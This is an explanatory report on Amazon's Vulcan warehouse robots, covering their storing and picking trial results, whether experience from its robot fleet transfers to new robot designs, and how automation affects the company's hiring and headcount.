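An employee often uses the new item itself as a wedge. Here the plank is the wedge, so the new item rarely rubs against the items around it. Hudson and colleagues attribute much of the low damage rate to this.

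### Results of the storing trial

The system stored more than 500,000 items in one large warehouse. That is a lot for a trial of a new robot, although Amazon's employees, who store more than 14 billion items a year, would need less than 19 minutes to store as many. The team analyzed the latest 100,000 attempts in detail, and people checked every outcome.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into an existing gap | After pushing goods aside |
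|---|---|---|---|
| Stored correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stored, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

About four fifths of the attempts used an existing gap. Pushing goods aside to make room failed more often and took longer. Including the time lost on failures, each item stored took about 12 seconds of robot time with an existing gap and 23 seconds when the robot had to make one.

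A failure that leaves the product in the gripper only wastes time. The 3,767 drops are more serious because a person has to deal with them. The paper confirms that "amnesty" is Amazon's word for an item that falls to the floor. At this drop rate and the speed the robots reached in March 2025, each robot would drop about ten items an hour. The robots also damaged 244 items, or about one in 400.

The most common cause of drops was a band that hadn't opened fully, which could catch the product and shoot it back out. The robot went ahead even when it detected an overlapping band, because 60 percent of those attempts still worked. Soft products also fell. One toy in a plastic bag bent over the edge of the compartment and slid to the floor, and the force sensors barely registered it because the toy was so easy to compress. More than a quarter of the damage came from falls. Another 14 percent involved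 books whose pages folded back as they went in, and 10 percent involved light boxes that the gripper crushed. The gripper always squeezed with 80 newtons of force, so a gentler grip for light products should keep many of those boxes intact.

In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, below their design target of 300 and the 243 averaged by people on the same floor. People were quicker with small items but slowed down for large ones and whenever they had to crouch or climb a ladder. Amazon could therefore gain from a robot that is slightly slower than a person. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, employees would work 4.5 percent faster and wouldn't need the ladders.

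### Choosing which item to store

Each attempt is a small gamble, because a failure wastes time but passing up a tight space leaves part of the pod empty. The system compares its options by the storing rate it can expect after the next attempt:

E = p(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p)N/(T + t₀)

N is the number of items stored so far, T is the time spent so far, and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. A success takes time t₁ and a failure takes t₀. Replacing the pod takes about six seconds, so a risky attempt can be worthwhile if it avoids replacing the pod.

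In the main trial, the robot used fixed rules instead of estimating p for each attempt. It gave priority to the kinds of movement that had succeeded most often and put the largest product into the smallest space that would hold it with some margin. The team then trained decision trees, the type of model Robin uses to rank grips, to estimate p from the product, the compartment and the movement. In a test that assigned pods to the two methods at random, the robot averaged 326 items an hour with the decision trees and 307.6 with the fixed rules. Hudson and colleagues put the gain at about 7 percent, though these averages differ by 6 percent, and given chance variation the true gain could be anywhere between roughly 2 and 10 percent. The test used a single robot station. Both rates are well above the monthly average of 224, perhaps because that average included more interruptions.

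Under the old rules, nearly all the recorded attempts involved products that only just fit within the margin, so during training the robot chose a random movement or accepted a tighter fit up to 5 percent of the time. The team also had to keep collecting new records as it changed the robot's movements. Records from an earlier design become less useful, so a large archive of operating data can go out of date.

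### How the robot retrieves an item

The picking robot has a different tool, which Park, Kulick and colleagues describe in *Vulcan Pick*. One arm holds the elastic bands open with a hook, which may take up to 70 newtons of force. A second arm carries a camera and a suction cup that can extend 20 centimeters into the compartment.

A trained model finds the right product by comparing the items in the compartment with photos that other Amazon equipment has taken of the same products. The software then looks for flat patches on the target and generates about 1,000 possible grips. It discards those that would cause a collision or touch a neighboring item, and scores the rest by criteria engineers wrote, such as how evenly the cup would meet the surface. Robin, by contrast, ranks its grips with a model trained on past outcomes.

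Once the cup grips the item, the arm moves it to the middle of the compartment to clear a metal bar at the side, lifts it over the lip and pulls it out. A small conveyor sits just below, so the item doesn't fall far.

The camera tracks everything in the compartment ten times a second during the pick. If the suction fails, the arm can try again at the item's new position, up to three times. If a neighboring item starts to come out as well, the arm stops and pushes both back in. Park and colleagues report that these corrections raised successes from 4,447 to 4,690 in 5,157 attempts, cutting failures by about a third. Both figures cover the same attempts, so the lower one presumably counts every pick that needed a correction as a failure.

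### Success per attempt and success per request

The picking trial ran at one station in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday. The station handled more than 12,000 customer requests. Park and colleagues give detailed counts for the last three months:

| Stage, January to March 2025 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 |
| Lost to system failures | 41 |
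| No plan for opening the bands | 24 |
| Bands did not open | 93 |
| No plan for picking the item | 1,246 |
| Pick attempted | 5,157 |
| Pick failed | 467 |
| Item retrieved correctly | 4,690 |

The two success rates use the same numerator:

4,690 / 5,157 = 90.9 percent of attempts

4,690 / 6,561 = 71.5 percent of requests

The first rate measures how well the arm performs once it has decided to act, which an engineer needs to know when improving the suction cup. A manager deciding how many people to keep at the other stations needs the second rate, which measures how much of the assigned work the robot completes. BTW Media argues that a buyer would need both, along with figures such as damage and the time employees spend on recovery.

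A robot can raise its success rate per attempt by turning down risky requests, while completing a smaller share of all requests. Suppose the robot had turned down another 500 risky requests, 300 of which it would have completed. Its success rate per attempt would have risen to 94.3 percent, but its rate per request would have fallen to 66.9 percent.

Even the 71.5 percent leaves out requests that Amazon's software classified as too difficult and never sent to the robot. The design goal was to handle up to 80 percent of customer requests. If the software had sent that share, the robot would have retrieved about 57 percent of everything customers ordered from those pods. Park and colleagues don't report the share it sent.

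They don't give a picking speed either. The trial's 12,000 requests over roughly 780 hours work out at about 15 an hour. That is far too slow for a warehouse, but much of the time went into connecting the station to existing software and fixing faults, so the average is a poor measure of how fast the arm can work. Only the storing robot has a published comparison with people.

### What happens to a failed request

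Suppose a customer orders shampoo, and the software assigns the request to Vulcan. A mobile robot brings the pod, the first arm opens the bands, and the camera shows the bottle behind a large book. The software doesn't plan grips for blocked items, so it cancels the pick and releases the pod. The warehouse system reassigns the request to an employee's station, and a mobile robot takes the pod there. The employee moves the book and picks up the bottle.

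If the request had gone to the employee first, the pod would have visited one station instead of two. The extra trip occupies a mobile robot and adds to floor traffic, and the pod may have to queue again at the second station. Park and colleagues warn that such transfers could cause congestion, though they didn't measure the effect.

Planning failures like this one sent 19.4 percent of all requests back to people. In 1,246 cases the robot had no plan for the pick, and in 24 it had no plan for the bands. Including physical failures and system faults, the robot left 1,871 requests unfinished, about two for every five items it retrieved. Not all of these would have required a full extra trip, since Vulcan may have taken another item from the same pod during the visit, or an employee's station may have needed the pod anyway. Amazon could measure the extra trips by comparing station visits per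 item with and without the robot.

Failed picks can create extra work. In 308 cases the arm didn't get the item out. In another 121 it pulled out more than one, and someone has to put the extra item back. It took the wrong item 16 times, for example when a compartment held black and white versions of the same earphones. It also dropped 20 items outside the conveyor and damaged 7.

### Using failures to screen requests

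The best way to avoid the extra trip is to predict the failure before the pod moves. Amazon's camera towers already photograph the pods to track stock. Vulcan's screening software uses these photos to check whether it can identify the item, whether anything blocks the item, whether there is room to move it past the lip and the metal bar, and whether the suction cup could grip it. Screening reduced planning failures from more than 60 percent of requests to less than 20 percent.

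The remaining failures involved items that had passed the screening, so they show where its checks are weak. In about 8 percent of all requests, the robot found no grip it could reach without a collision. In 7 percent the item was behind or underneath another one, and in 3 percent the robot couldn't identify the item with enough confidence. Engineers could retrain the screening models on tower photos paired with what the robot later found. Amazon already does something similar for the suction check, which it trains on grips calculated at the station.

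Failed picks could also help. The engineers could use cases where an item jams against the lip to test the check for room. The 121 multiple picks suggest that the software needs a fifth check, for unstable neighboring items. But the engineers should keep failures caused by a damaged suction cup or a calibration error out of this training data, or the software may learn to reject items that a working robot could pick. They should also check the age of each photo, because an employee may have put the book in front of the shampoo after the tower photographed the pod.

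The records don't show whether the robot could have handled the requests that the software rejected, just as they don't show whether the grips that Robin never tried would have worked. Park and colleagues plan to relax the checks gradually as the robot improves. Amazon could also send the robot a small random sample of rejected requests, though this would require some extra pod trips.

### What Vulcan has learned and what engineers programmed

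| Task | Storing robot | Picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting goods, bands and compartments | learned | learned |
| Deciding what to attempt | programmed rules; learned model in a separate test | mostly learned screening |
| Choosing where to grip or insert | programmed | programmed |
| Moving the arm | programmed, with force feedback | programmed, with force, suction and camera feedback |
| Responding to a failure | programmed | programmed, using learned tracking of the goods |

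Amazon says Vulcan learns from its own failures. The two papers describe a slower process in which engineers study the failures, change the programs and retrain some of the models. Much of the training also depended on human work. For the picking robot, people outlined the objects in more than 200,000 images of compartments.

The storing robot can produce some of its own labels, because the plank measures how much space each push creates. Using cameras alone, the software underestimated that space by 36 millimeters on average, partly because it couldn't predict how far soft goods would compress. Adding measurements from earlier pushes in the same compartment almost eliminated this bias, although individual estimates were still often off by several centimeters. A model trained on photos and past measurements had a typical error of about 2.5 centimeters on recorded data, compared with 4 for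 the programmed method, but the robot wasn't yet using the model in the trial.

The robot may next use learned movements instead of programmed ones. The picking team had improved it by fixing the most common failure, then the next most common, but expected this to become less efficient as the remaining failures grew rarer and more varied. The team therefore trained policies in simulation to control the arm directly from camera images. In early tests on a real robot, these policies succeeded about as often as the programmed movements and could recover from some near-failures, for example when taking an item from the bottom of a stack. But when such a policy fails, it is hard to find out why, and retraining it on one problem can make it worse at something else. The team has begun to recreate real failures in simulation to train the policy on them.

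### From the 2025 trials to wider use

Amazon's storing pilot used six robots when the company described it in May 2025, according to BTW Media. Amazon showed the robot, Vulcan, again in June 2026 at an event in Dartford, England, where it presented its European investment plans, BNN Bloomberg reported. In October, Scott Dresser said he expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027, according to Huxiu.

The robots that Amazon installs in 2027 may perform quite differently from those in the trials. Hudson and colleagues were working on a model that would abort an attempt when a band was in the way, and aimed to cut the share of attempts that end with the product still in the gripper from 9 percent to 3 percent. Park and colleagues had built a prototype blade that applies suction to the side of an item, which would help with books and other products that show only a narrow edge at the front. Both changes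 target common failures, so a current version probably succeeds more often than the robots did in early 2025.

Wider use would also produce far more records of contact with loose goods. But the expansion is still a plan, and Amazon could abandon Vulcan as it did Blue Jay, although Vulcan has been tested for longer in real warehouses. Hudson and colleagues wrote that expanding the storing system further would take a disproportionate effort to reduce drops and damage. At the trial's rates, 1,000 storing robots working 20 hours a day would drop almost 200,000 items daily.

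## Whether experience carries over from one kind of robot to another

Robin's records made Robin better at picking up packages, and DeepFleet learned to predict mobile robots' traffic from their movements. Training a new kind of robot on old experience is harder because its body and job may be different. Researchers call it *transfer* when training on one task or robot improves performance on another. Experiments since 2023 have found transfer mostly between robots with similar bodies and tasks. Amazon therefore probably has a real advantage in training a new warehouse arm or mobile robot, but a much smaller one in training a humanoid.

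### The argument for a fleet advantage

When Amazon hired the founders of Covariant in 2024, *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* set the startup's hundreds of robots against the 750,000 that Amazon had. The comparison suggests that Amazon could train better robots than its rivals simply because it has so many. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The fleet records data that a training program can use.
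2. The data are relevant to the new robot's task.
3. More of this data makes the new robot perform better.
4. The improvement is worth more than it costs.

The first premise looks doubtful because so few of the robots handle goods, and recording their work in detail takes effort. A job advertisement on AbilityLinks sought a product manager for Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics group to design a system that would send movements, video and force measurements from working robots back into training. The advertisement suggests that the system was unfinished, so the group's supply of fleet data was probably incomplete. The manager would also have to make the data anonymous and comply with privacy law, which matters because warehouse cameras may film employees.

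Still, a small fraction of a million robots can produce a lot of data. Ambi Robotics, which makes sorting robots for warehouses, trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from 150,000 hours of its robots' work. If Amazon had 1,000 arms working 20 hours a day, they would work 150,000 hours in seven and a half days. Ambi uses PRIME-1 for package picking, 3D perception and quality control, so records from one fleet can serve several purposes. The first premise therefore holds for Amazon's arms, and for its mobile robots where the new task is driving.

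### Transfer between bodies

Whether old records are relevant to a new robot is something researchers can measure. They train one policy on the new robot's records alone and another on the same records plus those of older robots. The gain from transfer is

G = S(new + old) − S(new)

where S is the success rate on the new robot. If the first policy succeeds in 70 percent of attempts and the second in 80, G is 10 percentage points. G can also be negative. For example, records from an arm that always reaches down from above could mislead one that has to reach sideways into a shelf.

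Open X-Embodiment (2023) was the first large test of whether experience carries over between kinds of robot. Google DeepMind and other institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained shared policies on part of the collection. At labs with little data, a shared policy succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the method each lab had been using. At labs with a lot of data, the same policy did no better than one trained on the lab's own recordings alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooled data.

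The project also tested a Google robot on skills that appeared only in the records of another robot, a small arm called WidowX. Trained without the other robots' records, the policy succeeded in 27.3 percent of attempts. Adding those records raised the rate to 75.8 percent, but it fell to 42.8 percent when the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset. Much of the gain therefore came from records that contained the relevant skills. But most of the data came from arms with two-finger grippers, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from a wheeled pod carrier to an arm.

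Later researchers found the collection difficult to use. *GR00T N1* (2025), which describes one of NVIDIA's humanoid models, compares pooled robot data to an archipelago of "data islands", because robots differ so much in their sensors, joints and control methods. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues add that the recordings vary in quality and the descriptions of tasks and actions are unreliable. A command of "5" might mean five centimeters on one robot and five degrees on another. Amazon designs its own robots, so it could avoid some of these problems by using the same units, clocks and labels on all of them.

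Results have improved since 2023. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model, tested on two different pairs of robot arms and a humanoid, could perform tasks on one robot that it had learned only on another. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, found in blind, randomized trials that policies trained on many tasks could learn complex new ones from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed. That study is more about transfer to new tasks than to new robots, but Amazon would need both.

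Even when a shared model succeeds, engineers still have work to do on the new robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, call this the embodiment gap, after the term for a robot's physical form. If an arm with two fingers and an arm with five receive the same command to move a cup three centimeters, they will touch the cup in different places, and one may tip it over. Engineers then have to adjust the grip, the force and the response to a slip. Two robots can reach the same success rate after very different amounts of this work, and published results rarely report how much was needed.

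Three of the researchers classified 21 systems or groups of methods by which part of the job still needs the most work on a new robot. They put none in the category for stopping safely and recovering from failure. They think this part is unsolved and that the field has not yet made it a central goal. Engineers may learn a lot about recovery from their experience with one arm, even if that arm's records can't train another arm to recover.

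### The number of robots and the variety of their records

The most direct test of fleet size involved 96 robots of the same kind. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), two-armed AgiBot G2 robots practiced tasks and shared a policy based on π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The longest task, which took two to three minutes, was to put a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and close it.

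After each failure, a program took up to three seconds of the recording from just before it and searched all the robots' successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It then trained the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments. If one robot dropped the charger, the policy could learn from another that had put it in place. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table, but gave no new demonstrations.

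The policy packed the box in 79.2 percent of attempts before this training. The rate rose to 86.7 percent with 16 robots and 98.3 percent with 96. With only eight robots, the policy got worse, perhaps because their successes covered too few of the situations in which it failed. RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for learning from deployment, scored 75 percent on the same task, although the researchers ran it for only one round. Each rate comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had not contributed training data.

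This is good evidence that a fleet can improve a policy for robots of the same model, but much weaker evidence that experience transfers to a new model. The search compares joint positions, so it would not work directly between arms with different joints.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Every robot practiced for the same time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much experience as 16. Letting the 16 robots practice six times as long would show whether more robots help even when the amount of data is the same, for example because their cameras, motors and tables differ slightly. Another result suggests that such differences matter. When a single robot practiced with human corrections, the policy sometimes did worse on other robots than it had before, perhaps because it had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's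 habits.

A simple calculation shows why more records from the same place soon become less useful. Suppose a warehouse has K equally common kinds of situation. After n records, the share that has appeared at least once is, on average,

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

If there are 1,000 possible situations, the first 1,000 records cover about 63 percent of them and the first 5,000 cover more than 99 percent. The next million records will almost all be repeats. To record new situations, Amazon would have to use a different building or give the robots different work.

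Some real situations are rarer than others, however, and a large fleet encounters the rare ones far more often than a single robot does. If a certain kind of torn package appears once in a million picks, an arm making 10,000 picks a day will encounter it about once every 100 days, while a thousand arms will encounter it about ten times a day. Amazon's arms also handle an exceptional variety of goods, but the floors, lights, conveyors and tools are similar from one site to the next. The fleet's records should therefore help more with unfamiliar products than with unfamiliar rooms.

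*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics company Generalist, describes regular improvements as data and model size increased, but smaller models eventually stopped benefiting from more data. A company with a huge archive may therefore need a larger model to make use of it, and may then have to compress that model to fit on a robot. Generalist acknowledged to The Robot Report that, even with these improvements, GEN-0 wasn't good enough for commercial use.

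Generalist reports that the model's successor, *GEN-1*, was trained on half a million hours of real-world data and had an average success rate of 99 percent on a set of tasks where the earlier model had reached 64 percent. It needed about an hour of robot data for each task. The company says that GEN-1 doesn't solve all tasks, and the 99 percent applies only to those the company chose to test. A thousand Amazon arms working 20 hours a day would reach half a million hours in 25 days, but most of those hours would be spent on the same few jobs.

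More data can't make up for a poor design either. Allshire and colleagues trained six versions of a policy on the same 7,000 hours of robot data and tested each 50 times per task. The best version cleared plastic bottles into a bin in 73.5 percent of attempts, while the worst never completed the task. None of the six turned all the mugs upright in more than 2 percent of attempts. The third premise is therefore true only if the additional records contain something new and the model can learn from it.

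### Cheaper ways to train a new robot

Old records may not be worth converting if the new robot can quickly collect its own. Suppose Robin's records would save a new arm 200,000 practice picks. Ten new arms making 10,000 picks a day each could make that many in two days, while engineers might spend weeks converting the old records.

But a new arm that drops every third bottle can't make 10,000 picks a day in a working warehouse. Domae and colleagues summarize the roboticist Ken Goldberg's argument that useful robot data will accumulate only once engineering and learning together make robots reliable enough to work. Old records are therefore most valuable at the start, when they can help a new robot become good enough to collect its own. Even without transfer, Amazon has the advantage of existing buildings where a tolerable robot can start work and technicians who can repair it.

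Other companies are trying to overcome the same obstacle without a fleet. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a model that the company says can control an unfamiliar robot without any demonstrations from it. Access starts at $3 an hour, and a pair of capable arms can cost as little as $2,000. If Dream-1 works well, a new company could begin with useful skills without having an archive of robot data. But Dream Labs offers it only for two-armed robots with parallel grippers, so it would not help with Robin, which uses suction cups, or a robot that carries pods. Warehouse work would also require much more than these initial skills.

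There are several alternatives to fleet records, each with its own gaps:

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | real goods, motor commands and outcomes | most other tasks, tools and surroundings |
| Remote-controlled demonstrations | good actions for a particular robot | cheap volume, since a person guides every attempt |
| Recordings of people's movements | a wide range of human skills | commands that suit the robot's joints |
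| Ordinary video | how objects move and change shape in many places | forces and motor commands |
| Simulation | exact labels and almost unlimited practice | some of the friction, softness and wear of real objects |

Remote control gives the most direct examples but is expensive. Allshire and colleagues published 3,553 hours of remote-control data covering 195 tasks, which they call the largest open collection of its kind. Generalist trained its base model without the large sets of remote-controlled demonstrations that earlier models relied on, according to The Robot Report. Generalist says that a later version, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

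Video is far more plentiful. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* points out that a model trained to describe images doesn't learn what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it, whereas a model trained to predict video has to represent such changes. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter robot model that trained first on video, images and sound. At its release, it had the highest success rate on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. Its developers still had to train it on actions, because a video of a hand closing on a mug doesn't show how hard the hand squeezes.

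These sources weaken the case that a company needs a million robots to build a capable model, but fleet records still have value. General data can teach a policy what bottles look like and roughly how they move, and records of real attempts can then reduce its failures on particular goods. Amazon can use both, while most competitors have to buy or build up records of real attempts.

### A new mobile robot in an old building

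Amazon's advantage is clearest when it puts a new mobile robot into a building where older ones have worked for years. It already has records of which crossings jam, when orders peak and how long pods wait at each station. Much of this depends on the layout and the orders, so it should still be useful when the robot changes.

The robot's own movement transfers less well. If it travels at speed v and slows down at rate a, its stopping distance is

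d = v² / 2a

A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second stops in about 1.1 meters if it slows by 1 meter per second every second. A heavier robot that slows at half that rate needs about 2.3 meters, so it has to leave a larger gap at crossings. A traffic model trained on the lighter robot would underestimate the resulting delays. A few days of records from the heavier robot might be enough to correct the model, since the map and the tasks are the same.

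The planned version of Proteus is a harder case because it will encounter people outside the docks too. Records from robots in fenced areas contain few examples of someone stepping out from behind a cart. Dent (2026) reported in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* that the planned version will also follow instructions in plain language, but that ability probably comes more from language models trained on text than from millions of hours of driving.

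### A new arm with a different gripper

Suppose Amazon replaces the suction cups on an arm with two fingers that open to 12 centimeters. The cups could easily pick up a flat box 40 centimeters wide, but the fingers can't get around it. The fingers can hold a mesh bag of toys, which the cups failed to pick up because air leaked through the holes. The old records would list the box as a success and the bag as a failure, so a model that copied those labels would wrongly rank the box as the better pick for the fingers.

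The images remain useful because the arm still has to find the edges of each package, recognize soft materials and see which package lies on top. Images of loose products even helped Wang and colleagues' model with packages, but both tasks used suction, so this didn't test transfer between grippers.

Research on grippers supports this division. *GraspGen X* (2026) calls choosing a grip the least transferable part of moving to a new robot, because existing methods need retraining whenever the gripper changes. Its solution is to train one model on many grippers so that the model can propose grips for a new gripper without retraining. The paper cites an earlier method that needs a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $4,000, a trivial amount for Amazon. Obtaining examples from enough different grippers is harder.

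Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* goes further and argues that the shape of the hand becomes secondary once a model understands how objects behave. The company says GEN-1 already works with many kinds of tools. If that is right, a variety of grippers may be more useful than a large number of identical ones. Robin, Sparrow and the picking version of Vulcan all use suction, so thousands of Amazon's arms add less variety than their number suggests. The version of Vulcan that stores goods has two paddles, and its records of squeezing and pushing may be the fleet's most useful data for training an arm with fingers.

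Amazon could test this cheaply by training two models on the same number of picks by the new arm, one of them after first training on images from the old arms, and comparing the results as in the formula for G. If the old images gave a gain that disappeared after a few days, they would only save time, but if the gain lasted, they would also make the finished arm better.

### A humanoid

A humanoid has two arms and usually two legs, so it has to keep its balance while it works. When it reaches for a shampoo bottle on a high shelf, its weight shifts, and pulling on a stuck bottle can tip it forward. A Robin arm is bolted to the floor, so its records contain nothing about keeping balance. Records of robots driving don't help a robot walk either.

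The fleet could still help the humanoid recognize the goods. Amazon has images of its products from many angles, along with records of which ones slide, bend or break. These would be useful for almost any warehouse robot, but the humanoid would first have to learn to stand, reach and hold things by other means. According to *GR00T N1*, the data available for any single type of humanoid would be orders of magnitude too small to train a general model. NVIDIA therefore combined a small amount of data from the robot itself with larger amounts of simulated data and human video.

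Some developers hope to share one model between arms and humanoids. RLDX-1, a model for five-fingered hands, is intended to work on single arms, pairs of arms and humanoids, according to SiliconANGLE. Its developer, the AWS customer RLWRLD, trained it on hundreds of terabytes of data from factories and service businesses. This suggests that working sites are useful for collecting humanoid training data if the recordings show hands at work. Amazon has many such sites, but it would have to make those recordings, because its million wheeled robots and suction arms haven't produced them.

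Amazon bought a humanoid maker in March 2026, apparently for uses outside its warehouses. Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) describes Sprout as a friendly robot for social spaces such as homes and schools. Homes have children, pets and furniture that gets moved, so warehouse records would help even less there. Tohumcu, the AWS manager who praised sharing experience among robots, also told 智东西 that safety and cost are still obstacles to using humanoids widely.

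### What Amazon's robotics researchers have used

Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics group (FAR) develops foundation models for robots. Its researchers include Pieter Abbeel and Rocky Duan, who came from Covariant. When Amazon announced that it had hired them and taken a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models, it said the models would help to generalize how its robots learn. Amazon already had hundreds of thousands of robots, so paying for the models and the team suggests that it lacked varied data on handling goods, or people who knew how to use such data, more than it lacked robots.

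FAR's best-known work on humanoids starts from human movement. IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions* is an interview about OmniRetarget, a project that won two awards at ICRA 2026, a major robotics conference. OmniRetarget converts a recording of a person into movements that a humanoid can perform. It preserves the relationships between the body, the object and the ground, so if the person was holding a box, the robot's hands stay on the box. If the robot copied the person's pose exactly, its shorter arms might not reach it. Policies trained on these movements have controlled a real humanoid through sequences of up to 30 seconds.

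FAR also maintains Holosoma, open software for training humanoids in simulation and moving the results to real robots. A lecture in Stanford CS224R (2026) recommends it to students. The six core contributors to the work by Allshire and colleagues were interns at FAR. They trained the published models on remote-controlled demonstrations by an inexpensive two-armed robot, with tasks such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets.

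These projects get their data from human movement, simulation and remote control, so they are not evidence that warehouse records help train a humanoid or a general model. The group may use such records in unpublished work. Its job advertisement refers to Amazon's "rich real-world datasets" and describes data as the company's main competitive advantage. The new manager's duties include filling gaps in the real data with simulation, and finding and discarding redundant records from the fleet.

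## What the robots mean for the number of jobs

Amazon employs about as many people as it did at the end of 2021, although it has added several hundred thousand robots since then. According to internal documents that The New York Times described in October 2025, the company hoped to keep its US workforce from growing until 2033 while selling twice as many products. Robots affect employment at Amazon mostly through jobs that are never created, which are much harder to count than layoffs.

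### More robots and more employees in Tracy

Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, could not predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own. IBTimes UK took the title of its article, *'Who Knows?'* (October 28, 2026), from his answer. Khan sees the robots at work every day, but he runs one building and does not set Amazon's hiring plans, so his remark is better evidence of uncertainty inside the company than of what will happen to jobs.

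Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, summarized Business Insider's visit to an Amazon warehouse where hundreds of robots work. Amazon told the reporters that the warehouse had about 1,000 employees when it opened in 2023 and now has more than 3,000, and that rising demand explains the increase. Khan estimated that one Robin arm does as much as two to seven people who used to sort packages by hand.

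Robots can replace sorters even as their building adds workers overall. If Tracy had 20 Robins (an invented number), they would do the work of 40 to 140 people, but the building has added about 2,000 workers.

But the growth doesn't show that the robots created those 2,000 jobs. New warehouses often open with only part of their eventual staff and hire the rest over the following years. Without the number of items Tracy handles, the change in labor per item is unknown. Each item takes 40 percent less labor than before if Tracy now handles five times as many as it did at first, but 50 percent more if it handles only twice as many.

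Comparisons with the past can also mislead because Tracy has an older Amazon warehouse. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014) put the older warehouse's staff at about 4,000, including 2,500 for the holiday rush. Today's figure of 3,000 is a quarter lower, but it is for a different building, and the 2014 figure is a seasonal peak.

### Layoffs, avoided hiring and jobs lost elsewhere

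Suppose a retailer has 1,000 warehouse employees and its volume doubles. The number it needs afterward is

E = E₀ × g × (1 − r)

where E₀ is the original number of employees, g is the growth in volume (here 2), and r is the fall in labor per item.

| Fall in labor per item | Employees afterward | Change in employment | Shortfall from the 2,000 needed without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,000 | +100% | 0 |
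| 40% | 1,200 | +20% | 800 |
| 50% | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |
| 60% | 800 | −20% | 1,200 |

With a 40 percent fall, the retailer can truthfully say that it installed robots and added 200 jobs, though a critic can point out that it would have added 1,000 without them. The missing 800 are *avoided hiring*, jobs that a company would have created if it had not automated.

Even the retailer in the last row may not have to lay anyone off. If 50 employees leave each month and it replaces only 40, it cuts the 200 jobs in 20 months. Amazon could do this easily, since its staff turnover is twice the industry average, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. So a lack of warehouse layoffs is weak evidence that robots aren't reducing employment.

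Amazon's large recent layoffs were of corporate staff, so they aren't evidence either way about how warehouse robots affect the number of jobs. The company cut about 16,000 jobs in early 2026 after some 14,000 in October 2025, as CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees* noted. Together, the cuts amounted to about 2 percent of its workforce.

Fortune pointed out that declining to create jobs is different from cutting existing employees. The difference matters a great deal to an Amazon employee with a mortgage, but less to a school leaver in a town where Amazon hires 200 people instead of the 1,000 it would otherwise have hired.

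Jobs can also move between towns. If Amazon opens a robotic center with 500 employees in one town and closes an older center with 600 in another, the first town gains 500 jobs, but Amazon employs 100 fewer people. Layoff figures may not show the second town's loss if the employees there transfer or leave on their own.

Other jobs disappear at competitors. If half of the retailer's extra volume in the 40 percent case came from rivals who need as much labor per item as the retailer once did, those rivals would lose 500 jobs. The retailer would add 200, so the industry would have 300 fewer. If the rivals respond by buying robots themselves, the industry may lose more. Karen Weise, the Times reporter who described Amazon's plans, said in a radio interview that Amazon's progress would put pressure on competitors to invest faster (WFAE, *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new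 jobs*, 2025, transcript).

### Amazon's headcount beside its robot count

The table combines three year-end employee counts from Amazon's annual reports with two newer employee counts and the company's occasional robot counts.

| Date | Employees worldwide | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 566,000 | more than 100,000 |
| 2022 | 1,541,000 | more than 520,000 |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | more than 750,000 |
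| first half of 2025 | 1.56 million | 1 million |
| October 2026 | almost 1.6 million | more than 1 million |

The 2017 robot count comes from Slashdot's *As Robots Move Into Amazon's Warehouses, What's Happening To Its Human Workers?*, which summarized a Times report. FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* took the 2025 headcount from Amazon's first-quarter results and noted a 3 percent increase from a year earlier. The last headcount comes from a Polish article, Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026).

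From 2017 to 2022, the number of robots grew about fivefold and the number of employees almost tripled. From 2022 to early 2025, the number of robots nearly doubled, but the number of employees rose by only about 1 percent. The choice of period therefore affects whether robots appear to create jobs or prevent hiring.

Neither period shows how robots affect the number of jobs, because other things changed too. During the pandemic, people bought far more online, so Amazon needed more employees and more robots. That both numbers rose together therefore doesn't mean that one caused the other. After the surge, Amazon had more warehouse space and staff than it needed, so it would have hired more slowly even without new robots.

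The headcount also covers much more than warehouses. It includes programmers and the staff of Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon bought in 2017, but not the drivers who work for Amazon's delivery contractors. Part-time and full-time employees each count as one person, so the total could stay the same while the hours of work fell.

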